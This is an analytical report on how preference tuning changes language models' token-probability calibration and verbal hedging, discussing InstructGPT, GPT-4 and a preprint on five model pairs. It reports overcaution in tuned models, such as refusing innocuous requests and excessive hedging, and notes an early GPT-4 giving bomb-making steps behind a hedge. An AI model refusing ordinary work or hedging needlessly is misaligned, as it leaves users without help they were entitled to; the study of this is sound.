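# Hedging and calibration in language models after preference tuning

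## Calibration, hedging and the two questions at issue

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by picking one token after another. A reader deciding how far to trust an answer can look at the probability the model gave to the words it wrote, and at whether the wording includes hedges such as "perhaps" or "I'm not sure".

Preference tuning, which trains a model on judgements of which of two answers is better, changes both the model's probabilities and how much it hedges. It has a reputation for making the probabilities less reliable and the prose less confident. OpenAI's own reports on InstructGPT and GPT-4, two early tuned models, supplied much of the first evidence. Recent work supports the claim about probabilities. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that tuned models in five families make 10 to 35 times as many errors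 at a probability of 0.95 or higher as their untuned versions. The claim about prose is in more doubt, since some studies find that tuning makes models hedge less. When a tuned model does hedge, the hedge might mark a weak answer, or it might be a habit of speech that came with a general carefulness.

### How post-training changes a model

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments of web text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, which has gone through the later stages of training, names Bush, adds the dates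 of his two terms and stops.

Post-training is everything that happens after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns the question-and-answer format by reproducing example answers token by token. Preference tuning comes next and works on whole answers. The model learns which of two responses is better, and therefore also what to avoid. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model then attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and is rewarded only for correct results. *Tulu 3* (2024) documents a recipe that applies the stages in this order to train the model of that name.

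Preference tuning has two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as those people would. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and fine-tunes the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026).

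The mathematics of the penalised objective is worth a moment, because it covers both halves of the reputation. Lambert derives the distribution over answers that would satisfy the objective perfectly:

$$\pi_{\star}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model splits its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between two answers, the first earns one more unit of reward, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds in favour of the first answer grow by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and its probability rises from 0.6 to 0.92. This happens whether or not the first answer is true. Similarly, an answer that opens with "perhaps"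 becomes more or less probable depending on how raters, or the model used in their place, scored that opening. Real training only approximates this optimum, and the size of the effect in practice has to be measured.

### Measuring confidence and measuring hedges

Token-level calibration is how closely the probability a model gives its answer tokens matches how often those answers are right. Under the definition used in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), answers with a confidence of 0.45 should be correct 45 times in 100. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) scores an answer of several tokens by the geometric mean of their probabilities, so that an answer does not get a lower score merely for being long. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 get a score of 0.6.

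The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \ldots, B_M$ by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct answers in a bin and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ the average confidence there. Zero is perfect. Concern about this quantity predates chatbots: *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration in neural networks was getting worse even as their classification errors fell.

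AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

AUROC and ECE can disagree because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, while ECE depends on their size. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the scores don't help identify the errors. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes the opposite case, a hypothetical set of 10,000 answers whose confidence never exceeds 0.001, with every right answer scoring slightly above every wrong one. AUROC is then 1, although the scores would badly mislead anyone who took them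 as probabilities.

Two confidence signals can look equally well calibrated and still differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared two signals from a model that answers questions about images, using clean images on which it was 99% accurate. The confidence the model wrote out and the confidence read from its internals looked the same on a calibration plot, because both were high and so was accuracy. On the same predictions, the written confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, which is about chance, and the internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.92.

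Kim and Kang found a similar split between ECE and AUROC using one signal. They took answers from five instruction-tuned models on four question sets and measured the probability of each fixed answer in different contexts, including a bare question and the longer prompt that had originally produced the answer. Average ECE was 0.309 with the bare question and 0.308 with the longer prompt, while average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The average confidence score also rose from 0.149 to 0.732, and models that had been underconfident in 18 of 20 settings became overconfident in all 20. ECE can stay the same despite such a reversal because it takes absolute differences. The shift was weaker in the untuned versions of the five models, so someone comparing a model before and after tuning could mistake the effect of a changed prompt for an effect of training.

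Two further measures do not use answer-token probabilities. Stated confidence is a probability or confidence level that the model writes out when asked, and researchers can score it with ECE and AUROC. Semantic uncertainty is how much a model's answers differ in meaning when someone asks the same question repeatedly. If ten replies differ in phrasing but all date a treaty to 1648, semantic uncertainty is zero. If seven replies give 1648 and three give 1659, researchers can express it as the entropy of the split, $-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 0.61$. A model that makes the same mistake ten times also scores zero, so this measure too reflects the model's consistency and only indirectly its accuracy.

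A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, call it a weakener, as in "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". They distinguish it from the strengthener ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") and the plain statement, which has neither. The hedge rate is the share of answers that contain at least one hedge, so it depends on which expressions are on the researchers' list. Zhou and colleagues built their list by reading model outputs, writing search patterns for the expressions they found and checking samples of 100 by hand. They repeated this six times, until the patterns were more than 90% accurate, and ended with 105 weakeners and 76 strengtheners. They warn that other text may need a different list, so hedge rates from different studies are not strictly comparable.

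A hedge also does not correspond to a single probability. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

### One hundred questions

It matters to a reader which answers a model hedges, and hedge rate and ECE together don't show this. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It gives every answer a probability of 0.95, so all the answers fall in one bin and ECE is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. It hedges 50 of the answers. Both measures would be the same whether those 50 included all 40 wrong answers or none of them.

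| | Hedges spread evenly | Hedges fall on weak answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers that are right | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Unhedged answers that are right | 30 of 50 (60%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Hedge rate | 50% | 50% |
| ECE of token probability | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| AUROC of token probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUROC, using the absence of a hedge as confidence | 0.5 | 0.81 |

A reader who skips every hedged answer gains nothing if the model spreads its hedges evenly, but is left with answers that are right nine times in ten if the model hedges on its weak answers. The two models would look identical in a study that reported only the hedge rate and the ECE.

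The bottom row uses the hedge as a crude confidence score with two levels. For the same purpose, Ulmer and colleagues use Yule's Y, which is 1 when strengtheners appear only on right answers and weakeners only on wrong ones, and −1 when the pattern is reversed. With unhedged answers in place of strengthened ones, Y is 0 for the evenly spread hedges and 0.64 for the informative ones. The second value is the difference between √(45 × 35), from the answers where wording and correctness agree, and √(5 × 15), from those where they conflict, divided by their sum.

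Every answer in the right-hand column has the same token probability, so the hedges cannot be tracking that. They must be tracking something else that correlates with error, perhaps semantic uncertainty or the apparent difficulty of the topic. Correctness is therefore only a stand-in for the model's own uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) makes this distinction explicit and evaluates hedging by faithfulness, meaning how well it matches the model's own uncertainty, rather than by whether the answer is true. By that standard, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is right not to hedge it, even if that is unhelpful to the reader.

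### Two readings of a hedge

The epistemic reading is that a model hedges when its own uncertainty is high. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) relies on this reading to test whether models express doubt without being asked. It counts the hedge words in a response and treats a higher count as more uncertainty.

On the stylistic reading, a model hedges according to topic, tone and what raters rewarded, regardless of its own uncertainty. Drawing on the linguistics literature, Ulmer and colleagues note that people also hedge out of politeness, in front of a superior, when a decision has serious consequences, and to escape blame if they turn out to be wrong. A model trained on human text could plausibly have learned all these habits, along with using "maybe" to express uncertainty.

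Ulmer and colleagues also looked for such habits in six commercial models. They posed the same 250 trivia questions under different invented relationships, such as an employee who wants to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. In the neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty either in words or in numbers, or not at all. When the model spoke as a citizen addressing a monarch, most answers expressed some uncertainty, often in both forms. How well these expressions matched correctness varied sharply between relationships. Since the questions did not change, their difficulty cannot explain the shift. But the prompts told the models to play a role, and a model can hedge more when addressing a king while still hedging most on the answers it is least sure of. The experiment shows that setting affects hedging but does not rule out that uncertainty does too, and a mixture of the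 two seems more likely than either alone.

*Saying More Than They Know* (2026), a study of mismatches between rhetoric and knowledge, notes that earlier computational work did not distinguish "performed hesitancy" from genuine expressions of doubt.

### The bundle hypothesis

If hedging is at least partly a manner, it may be part of a broader one that includes caution and deference. Caution is a tendency to refuse, warn or choose the safer option. Deference is a tendency to yield to the user, an authority or an expert instead of taking a position. This report uses "the bundle hypothesis", which is not an established term, for the hypothesis that harmlessness training raises all three.

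Harmlessness training is preference tuning on comparisons about harm. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, such as help with a bank robbery, and saw two candidate responses at each step. Their preferences became training data. The paper expressly left honesty to other techniques. So if such training did increase hedging, it probably did so as a side effect, because guarded replies won comparisons about harm and the model then carried their tone over to harmless questions.

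Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers one account of how traits might spread in this way. According to its "persona selection model", set out on its Alignment Science Blog, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then explain much of the model's behaviour. If so, training that favours refusals might select a generally timid character, and timid characters in human writing also say "perhaps" and suggest asking an expert. These traits need not occur together, though, because a character can be firm about what it will not do and blunt about everything else.

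Evidence on individual traits in the bundle is easier to find than evidence on the whole bundle. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) found that alignment training made models more risk-averse in investment decisions, and that explicit instructions did not easily override the change, which supports the part of the hypothesis about caution. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) coded the wording of refusals by 16 models and found no hedging in any of them, so a response can be cautious without hedging. This counts less against the hypothesis than it may seem to, because a refusal concerns what the model will do, which leaves little to be unsure about, and a model that refuses often might still hedge often when it does answer.

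### Two questions, four combinations

Whether a model's hedging follows its uncertainty is a separate question from whether its hedging rises and falls with caution and deference. A hedge can be both an honest report and a symptom of timidity, and the two questions require different comparisons. To test whether hedging follows uncertainty, one compares the questions on which a single model hedges with those on which it does not. To test whether hedging follows caution and deference, one compares different models, or stages in the training of one model, to see whether those that hedge more also refuse and defer more.

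Both answers can be yes. Suppose a model hedges whenever its uncertainty passes some threshold, and harmlessness training lowers that threshold. Before training, the model hedges the 20 least certain of every 100 answers, and afterwards it hedges the 50 least certain. Hedging has risen along with caution, as the bundle hypothesis predicts, but at both stages the model hedges the answers it is least certain about. Readers can still use the hedges, though each one now signals milder doubt than before.

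Hedging might instead depend on a model's uncertainty and not on its caution. The model would then hedge less as it became surer of its answers and more on obscure topics, and changes in how often it refused would not affect how often it hedged. Harmlessness training would not be the source of hedging.

Hedging would be most troubling if it varied with the model's caution and deference but not with its uncertainty. It would then be part of a general guardedness, and a developer who made the model more careful about dangerous requests would also add uninformative qualifications to its harmless answers.

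The remaining combination, no to both, is the easiest to overlook. Hedging could be a style unrelated to refusing or deferring. Raters might have liked a modest tone in medical answers, or the writers of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning might have said "generally" a great deal. A "no" to the first question therefore does not establish a "yes" to the second. In the example of the evenly spread hedges, the 50 useless hedges could equally come from a timid model or from a bold one that hedges out of habit. Distinguishing the two would require measuring refusal and deference alongside hedging, across several models or stages of training.

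## InstructGPT and GPT-4: developers report hedging after tuning

The claim that tuning makes a model hedge goes back to a short remark in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how they turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their largest model still made simple mistakes, including that it "can overly hedge". When asked a simple question, it sometimes replied that there was no one answer and offered several, even when the context made one answer fairly clear. The researchers noticed this while using the model and did not count how often it happened.

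One of their examples asks what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT's answer begins "There is no way to accurately predict what will happen". It then lists unpredictable factors, such as the cannonball's density, and ends with possible outcomes ranging from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers commented that the pumpkin would probably explode. They chose the question to illustrate the fault but did not select among the model's answers.

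GPT-3 answered the same question without hedging, claiming that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. But this answer is a poor baseline because GPT-3 received only the question, with no indication that an answer should follow, and a model that is only continuing text has little reason to hedge. InstructGPT's caution may also have been justified. If it inherited some of GPT-3's confusion about pumpkins, it had reason to be unsure, but nobody measured its uncertainty.

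### From the labellers' instructions to the model

Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told about 40 contract labellers to reward epistemic humility, or admitting the limits of one's knowledge. Hedges are the easiest sign of humility to spot in a short text, so labellers may have ranked hedged outputs higher even when the answer was plain. The reward model, trained on those rankings, would have learned to give hedged outputs higher scores. In the last stage, the language model was trained on about 31,000 prompts with only the reward model scoring its outputs, so no labeller could mark down unnecessary hedging.

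The training objective for the reward model shows how little encouragement this path needs. For a prompt $x$ and a pair of outputs in which labellers preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\bigr)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Minimising it makes the difference between two scores approach the log odds that a labeller prefers the first output. Suppose, as an invented case, that labellers choose the hedged version of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The hedged version then scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. InstructGPT's training used a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.02. Under the formula for the ideal optimum in the previous section, the odds in favour of the hedged answer would grow by a factor of more than 600 million.

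In practice, training stops far short of that optimum, and the InstructGPT team also mixed in ordinary web text to preserve the model's other abilities. The team observed excessive hedging only occasionally. Still, the arithmetic means that a mild preference for hedging among labellers could have been enough for the model to pick up the habit.

The researchers wrote the instructions, so their statement that they asked for humility is good evidence that they did. However, the excerpt they printed contains no rule asking for it, and one of its examples discourages hedging. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject the premise and should not answer "It's not totally clear". The excerpt also counts long or rambling answers as unhelpful. But it comes from the final evaluations, and the instructions changed during the project, so labellers may have worked from different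 wording when they produced the training data.

The steps after the instruction are conjecture, and Ouyang and colleagues presented them that way. They did not report how often labellers preferred hedged outputs or compare the reward model's scores for hedged and plain versions of the same answer, a test that later researchers ran on other reward models. Labellers recorded 11 yes-or-no attributes for each output, including whether it made up facts and whether it expressed an opinion, but not whether it hedged. Recording that could have shown whether hedging increased with training.

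The hedging could instead come from supervised fine-tuning, where the model may have copied hedges from example answers that labellers wrote. The length of those answers is slight evidence against this. For prompts that the labellers wrote themselves, half of the example answers were 18 tokens or shorter, while the pumpkin answer runs to nearly 100 words. The later stages therefore seem more likely to have encouraged the long, many-sided reply, although short examples can contain hedges too.

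TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, provides the closest thing to a count of hedged answers. The InstructGPT paper reports the share of answers that were true and the share that were both true and informative. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share that were true but uninformative, such as "I have no comment". The table shows this difference for the largest models. The supervised model was fine-tuned only on labellers' example answers, and it is not the exact version from which reinforcement learning started.

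| True but uninformative answers | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example questions and answers in the prompt | 3% | 24% | 2% |
| Instruction to decline unless certain | 23 of 57 points informative, so 34% | 41% | 32% |
| Both | 20% | 65% | 30% |

In one GPT-3 cell, 57% of answers were true and 23% were both true and informative, so 34% were true but uninformative. InstructGPT gave fewer such answers than the supervised model under all three prompts, so the reward model does not seem to have favoured noncommittal answers. The suspected path is still possible, because an answer like the pumpkin one, which hedges and then lists several possibilities, can pass as informative.

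The paper is also relevant to the bundle hypothesis. While producing the training data, labellers prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT began "There is no guaranteed way" and then gave advice, so it hedged without being cautious. This is a single answer to a hand-picked prompt, but together with the labellers' priorities it makes harmlessness training an unlikely source of InstructGPT's hedging.

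### GPT-4's calibration plot

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two calibration plots, one for the pretrained model and one for the model after post-training. Both use the same subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 academic and professional subjects. For each question, OpenAI took the probability that the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D, sorted these probabilities into bins, and plotted how often the choices in each bin were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose about tenfold, from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

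The plot includes the model's probabilities for all four answer letters, so a question with probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 contributes four points. The ECE in the previous section uses only the answer given. Including the other three letters can make a model look better calibrated.

Suppose a model gives its top choice a probability of 0.95, splits the remaining 0.05 evenly among the other three, and is right on 80% of questions. Its ECE is 0.15 if only the top choices are counted. If all four letters are counted, the top choices are a quarter of the points, with a gap of 0.15. Each of the other letters gets a probability of about 0.017 and is correct about 6.7% of the time, a gap of 0.05, so the ECE is 0.075. If the printed values cover all the plotted points, GPT-4 could therefore have an ECE of 0.074 and still be overconfident by about 15 percentage points in the answers it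 picked.

The loss of calibration probably does not reflect a loss of knowledge. The pretrained and tuned models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI used elsewhere in the report. Post-training seems to have changed the probabilities the model gave its answers more than which answers it favoured, as one would expect if training for reward sharpens those probabilities.

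The GPT-4 comparison is much stronger before-and-after evidence than the remark about InstructGPT, but it covers only one model and one kind of question. OpenAI did not report the number of questions or the prompt, and Kim and Kang's later results show that changing the prompt alone can greatly change confidence. The second plot shows the model after all of its post-training, so it cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI also did not report an AUROC, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4's probabilities had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones or had only become too extreme.

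### Hedging as a fault and as a safeguard

GPT-4's reputation for hedging rests on prose descriptions. In the technical report, OpenAI warned that after RLHF its models could become overly cautious on safe inputs, "refusing innocuous requests or excessively hedging", and attributed such behaviour to gaps in the instructions to labellers. For InstructGPT, the suspected cause was that labellers had followed an instruction to reward humility too closely. The two explanations are compatible, since such an instruction is underspecified if it doesn't say when humility is appropriate, but OpenAI reported no test of either.

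OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a companion document about the model's risks, attributes the same two faults to "GPT-4-early", a version trained to follow instructions but with only minimal safety measures. The launch version had further training for helpfulness and harmlessness. Excessive hedging was therefore present before most of the harmlessness training, which fits poorly with the bundle hypothesis. But the early version also refused harmless requests, and OpenAI treated the refusals and the hedging as one problem of overcaution. That grouping is the closest either document comes to the bundle hypothesis, and it only describes two faults in one model, without any measurement of whether they rise and fall together.

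In some of the printed examples, caution and hedging changed separately. When someone asked how to create a bomb, an early GPT-4 began "There is no definitive answer" and then offered general steps, much as InstructGPT had done with shoplifting. A later version was more cautious and refused outright, without hedging. When someone asked where to find cheap cigarettes, the early version refused, while the later one listed places to buy them, still with warnings about health before and after. OpenAI selected these examples to show its progress on refusals, so they do not show how common either pattern was.

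The main remedy was also aimed at refusals. OpenAI had GPT-4 classify outputs against a written rubric and added the result to the reward during training. The sample rubric separates refusals in the desired style, evasive or rambling refusals, disallowed content, and safe answers. A safe answer would fall in the same class whether it was full of qualifications or had none. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, the previous model, but published no corresponding figure for hedging.

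Hedging was also partly deliberate. OpenAI listed "hedging language within the model" among its existing safeguards against overreliance, which means trusting a model too much and missing its mistakes. A phrase like "I'm not certain" is meant to prompt the user to check the answer.

The GPT-4 system card is best known in this debate for its remark that the model "still displays a tendency to hedge". OpenAI reported that early studies suggested this might encourage overreliance, because users come to trust a model that seems careful. It added that users might pay less attention to hedges over time. Users could then trust unhedged answers too much and fail to tell hedged answers from the rest.

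Both effects depend on which answers the model hedges. As in the earlier example of 100 questions, a user gains from trusting the unhedged answers only if the model hedges the weak ones. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 did not always admit its limitations accurately, and pointed to its tendency to make things up. The card gives no design, sample or result for the early studies, so the link from hedging to overreliance is a reasonable hypothesis with little published support.

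OpenAI also notes in the card that some versions of GPT-4 hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. This is hard to explain as uncertainty about a fact, and it is more likely that the model had learned to treat anything resembling a political controversy as having two sides, as expected under the stylistic reading. OpenAI raised the hedging as a harm in itself, because hedging on that question can demean women.

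### Joining the two observations

The calibration plot and the remarks on hedging describe different kinds of output, so together they do not show that tuning made GPT-4's probabilities overconfident and its prose underconfident. The plot covers single-letter answers on a multiple-choice test, where the model has no room to hedge. The hedging appeared in free text, where many different wordings can express the same answer and no single token's probability represents the whole answer. Neither document gives both a probability and a hedge for the same answer, so a reader cannot check whether GPT-4 hedged where its probabilities were low.

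There is also no count of hedges before tuning. For GPT-4, OpenAI chose to compare the early and launch versions and left out the pretrained model, which its outside testers had found difficult to use. But Ouyang and colleagues had already shown that GPT-3 can follow instructions better when the prompt includes a few examples, and researchers could count hedges in answers obtained that way.

Casual observation is a poor way to judge how much a model hedges, because it catches some errors of tone more easily than others. People report a needless hedge on an easy question as hedging, but they report a falsehood stated without a needed hedge as a hallucination. Complaints about excessive hedging can therefore accumulate even if a model hedges less overall than it did before tuning. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card describes both the model's tendency to hedge and mistakes that were more convincing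 than those of earlier GPT models, partly because of its authoritative tone.

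## Token probabilities before and after post-training

OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 covered one model on one multiple-choice test, and nobody outside the company could repeat the comparison without the pretrained version. Developers of open-weight models often release both the pretrained and the tuned version, so anyone can test both on the same questions. *The Alignment Paradox*, a preprint from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, does this for five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

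### Confident errors in five pairs of models

The researchers used 22,267 factual questions: 12,509 from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works, and 9,758 from TriviaQA, a set of questions by trivia enthusiasts. They prompted the models for the name alone, which left no room for hedges. Each model generated its most probable token at each step, and a program compared the answer with a list of accepted names. Confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the same score Kim and Kang used.

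The main result is the number of wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 or higher. The table gives each figure before and after post-training. The middle column is calculated from the study's counts of right and wrong answers in that confidence range.

| Model pair | Wrong answers at 0.95 or higher | Share of answers at 0.95 or higher that are wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
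| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

After tuning, the number of high-confidence errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35. That count exaggerates the loss of reliability, because the tuned models also gave many more correct answers with high confidence (Qwen3-8B went from 1,885 to 5,140). The error rate among high-confidence answers rose by a factor of 3 to 10, which is still a large change. A well-calibrated model should get at most about 5% of its answers wrong when its confidence is 0.95 or higher. All five pretrained models met that standard, but none of the tuned models did.

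Few of these errors are grading mistakes. Two annotators checked 500 of the tuned models' confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false. In one of the preprint's examples, Qwen3-8B gave Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan with a confidence of 0.987 (the capital is Regina).

### Conflicting counts

The preprint gives the same kind of counts in several places, but they are inconsistent. The next table shows the counts from the main comparison next to those from a breakdown by question set, summed over the two sets.

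| Model pair | Main comparison | Breakdown by question set |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 (14.1×) | 63 → 1,630 (25.9×) |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 (35.4×) | 92 → 924 (10.0×) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 (15.7×) | 23 → 672 (29.2×) |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 (19.8×) | 113 → 1,130 (10.0×) |

Qwen3-8B has the largest increase in the main comparison, a ratio of 35.4, but is tied for the smallest in the breakdown. The breakdown instead lists 35.4 for LLaMA-3-8B, an older model that is missing from the main comparison. The ratio of 10.0 belongs to Mistral-Nemo-12B in the main comparison and to the two Qwen models in the breakdown. Misprinted ratios cannot explain the conflict, because each ratio matches the counts beside it. A table that follows models through the stages of training gives a third count, 63, for the pretrained LLaMA-3.1-8B.

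The main comparison and the breakdown also conflict on accuracy, which falls by 8 to 11 percentage points in every pair in the main comparison but rises for every model listed in the breakdown. If Mistral-7B lost 10.7 points of accuracy, that loss alone could account for more than a third of the rise in its ECE. If its accuracy improved, as the breakdown reports, the rise in ECE must come entirely from higher confidence.

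Different prompts might explain why the two sets of figures differ, but this is a guess based on Kim and Kang's finding that prompts alone can change confidence greatly. In both sets, confident errors grow at least tenfold in every pair. In the breakdown, the share of confident answers that are wrong rises from about 1% or less to between 6% and 15%. So the direction of the effect seems credible, but the ranking of the models and any claims about how tuning changed accuracy do not.

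### Removing the chat template

Tuned models normally receive a question inside a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The template itself might raise confidence, so the tests also included three tuned models run without it.

| Wrong answers at 0.95 or higher | Pretrained | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
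| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

*The Alignment Paradox* attributes most of the increase in confident errors after tuning to the changed weights and only a minor part to formatting. This is true if the increase is measured as a ratio, since without any template the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the pretrained ones. But formatting accounted for much of the increase in the number of errors. Removing the template eliminated about half of the added errors for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B.

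According to the preprint, the pretrained models and the tuned models without a template received identical prompts, but the prompts in its appendix differ. The prompts for the pretrained models included an instruction and two solved examples before the question, while those for the tuned models contained only the question. The tuned models might have been more confident with the same two examples, in which case the test understates the effect of the weights.

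The distinction matters more for explaining the effect than for using a tuned model, because chat products apply the template to every question and the model learned how to respond to the template during post-training.

### How much of the change precedes preference tuning

Comparing a pretrained model with a finished one shows the combined effect of all post-training stages. To separate the stages, the researchers used Tülu 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. Its answers averaged about three tokens at every checkpoint, so the counts are comparable. First-token entropy, in the last column, measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible first tokens of an answer.

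| Tülu 3 checkpoint | Wrong answers at 0.95 or higher | Share of answers at 0.95 or higher that are wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 63 | 4.2% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 8.0% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 |

In this model, supervised fine-tuning accounted for 25% of the added confident errors, 42% of the rise in the error rate among confident answers, and 48% of the fall in entropy. DPO, the preference-tuning stage that followed, accounted for 46%, 38% and 40% on the same measures, and RLVR accounted for the rest. Preference tuning therefore contributed less than half of each change, although people often attribute the effect to it.

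In the other lineage, from Mistral-7B to the chat model Zephyr, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. The fall after SFT is an artefact of answer length. The fine-tuned model replied in sentences of about ten tokens, and because a sentence can be worded in many equally good ways, the average probability fell below the 0.95 threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, the fine-tuned model made slightly more confident errors than the pretrained one, 1,473 against 1,341. First-token entropy fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after SFT and to 0.70 after DPO, so again about half of the fall came before preference tuning. This measure is less informative for Zephyr, because the first token of a full sentence is often a word like "The" and not part of the name.

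Some of the sharpening during SFT is probably harmless. A pretrained model has to spread probability over the many ways a text might continue after a question. Once it has learned that a short answer comes next, it can stop spreading probability over other kinds of continuation. This would lower entropy without making the model more confident of any fact, but it would not by itself explain why the error rate among confident answers doubled.

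### Why the DPO loss keeps widening the margin

For each pair of a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the margin $\Delta$ measures how far DPO has moved the model towards the chosen answer, relative to the reference model from which training started:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

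The loss for the pair is $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Its derivative with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

which is negative for every finite $\Delta$. A slightly wider margin always lowers the loss, and there is no point at which the model has separated the two answers by enough. The pressure does fade. With $\beta = 0.1$, the derivative is −0.05 at a margin of 0, about −0.012 at 20, and less than a hundred-thousandth in size at 100.

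*The Alignment Paradox* states as a theorem that, on facts the model does not know, DPO drives the margin to infinity and the probability of the top token to one. The derivative is correct, but it does not by itself establish the conclusion. Training stops after a finite number of steps. The margin can also widen because the rejected answer becomes less probable, even if the chosen answer becomes no more probable. Finally, the preference pairs barely overlap with the test questions, so any sharpening has to carry over from one kind of text to another.

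One experiment applied DPO to Mistral-7B. The paper in places calls the starting point an unaligned base model, but it was the instruction-tuned version, which already made 1,615 confident errors. After one pass over 3,000 preference pairs, the model made about 1,630, and after eight passes over the same pairs it made 2,409. By the tenth pass the count had fallen to 2,137, while accuracy had dropped from about 47.6% to 42.9%.

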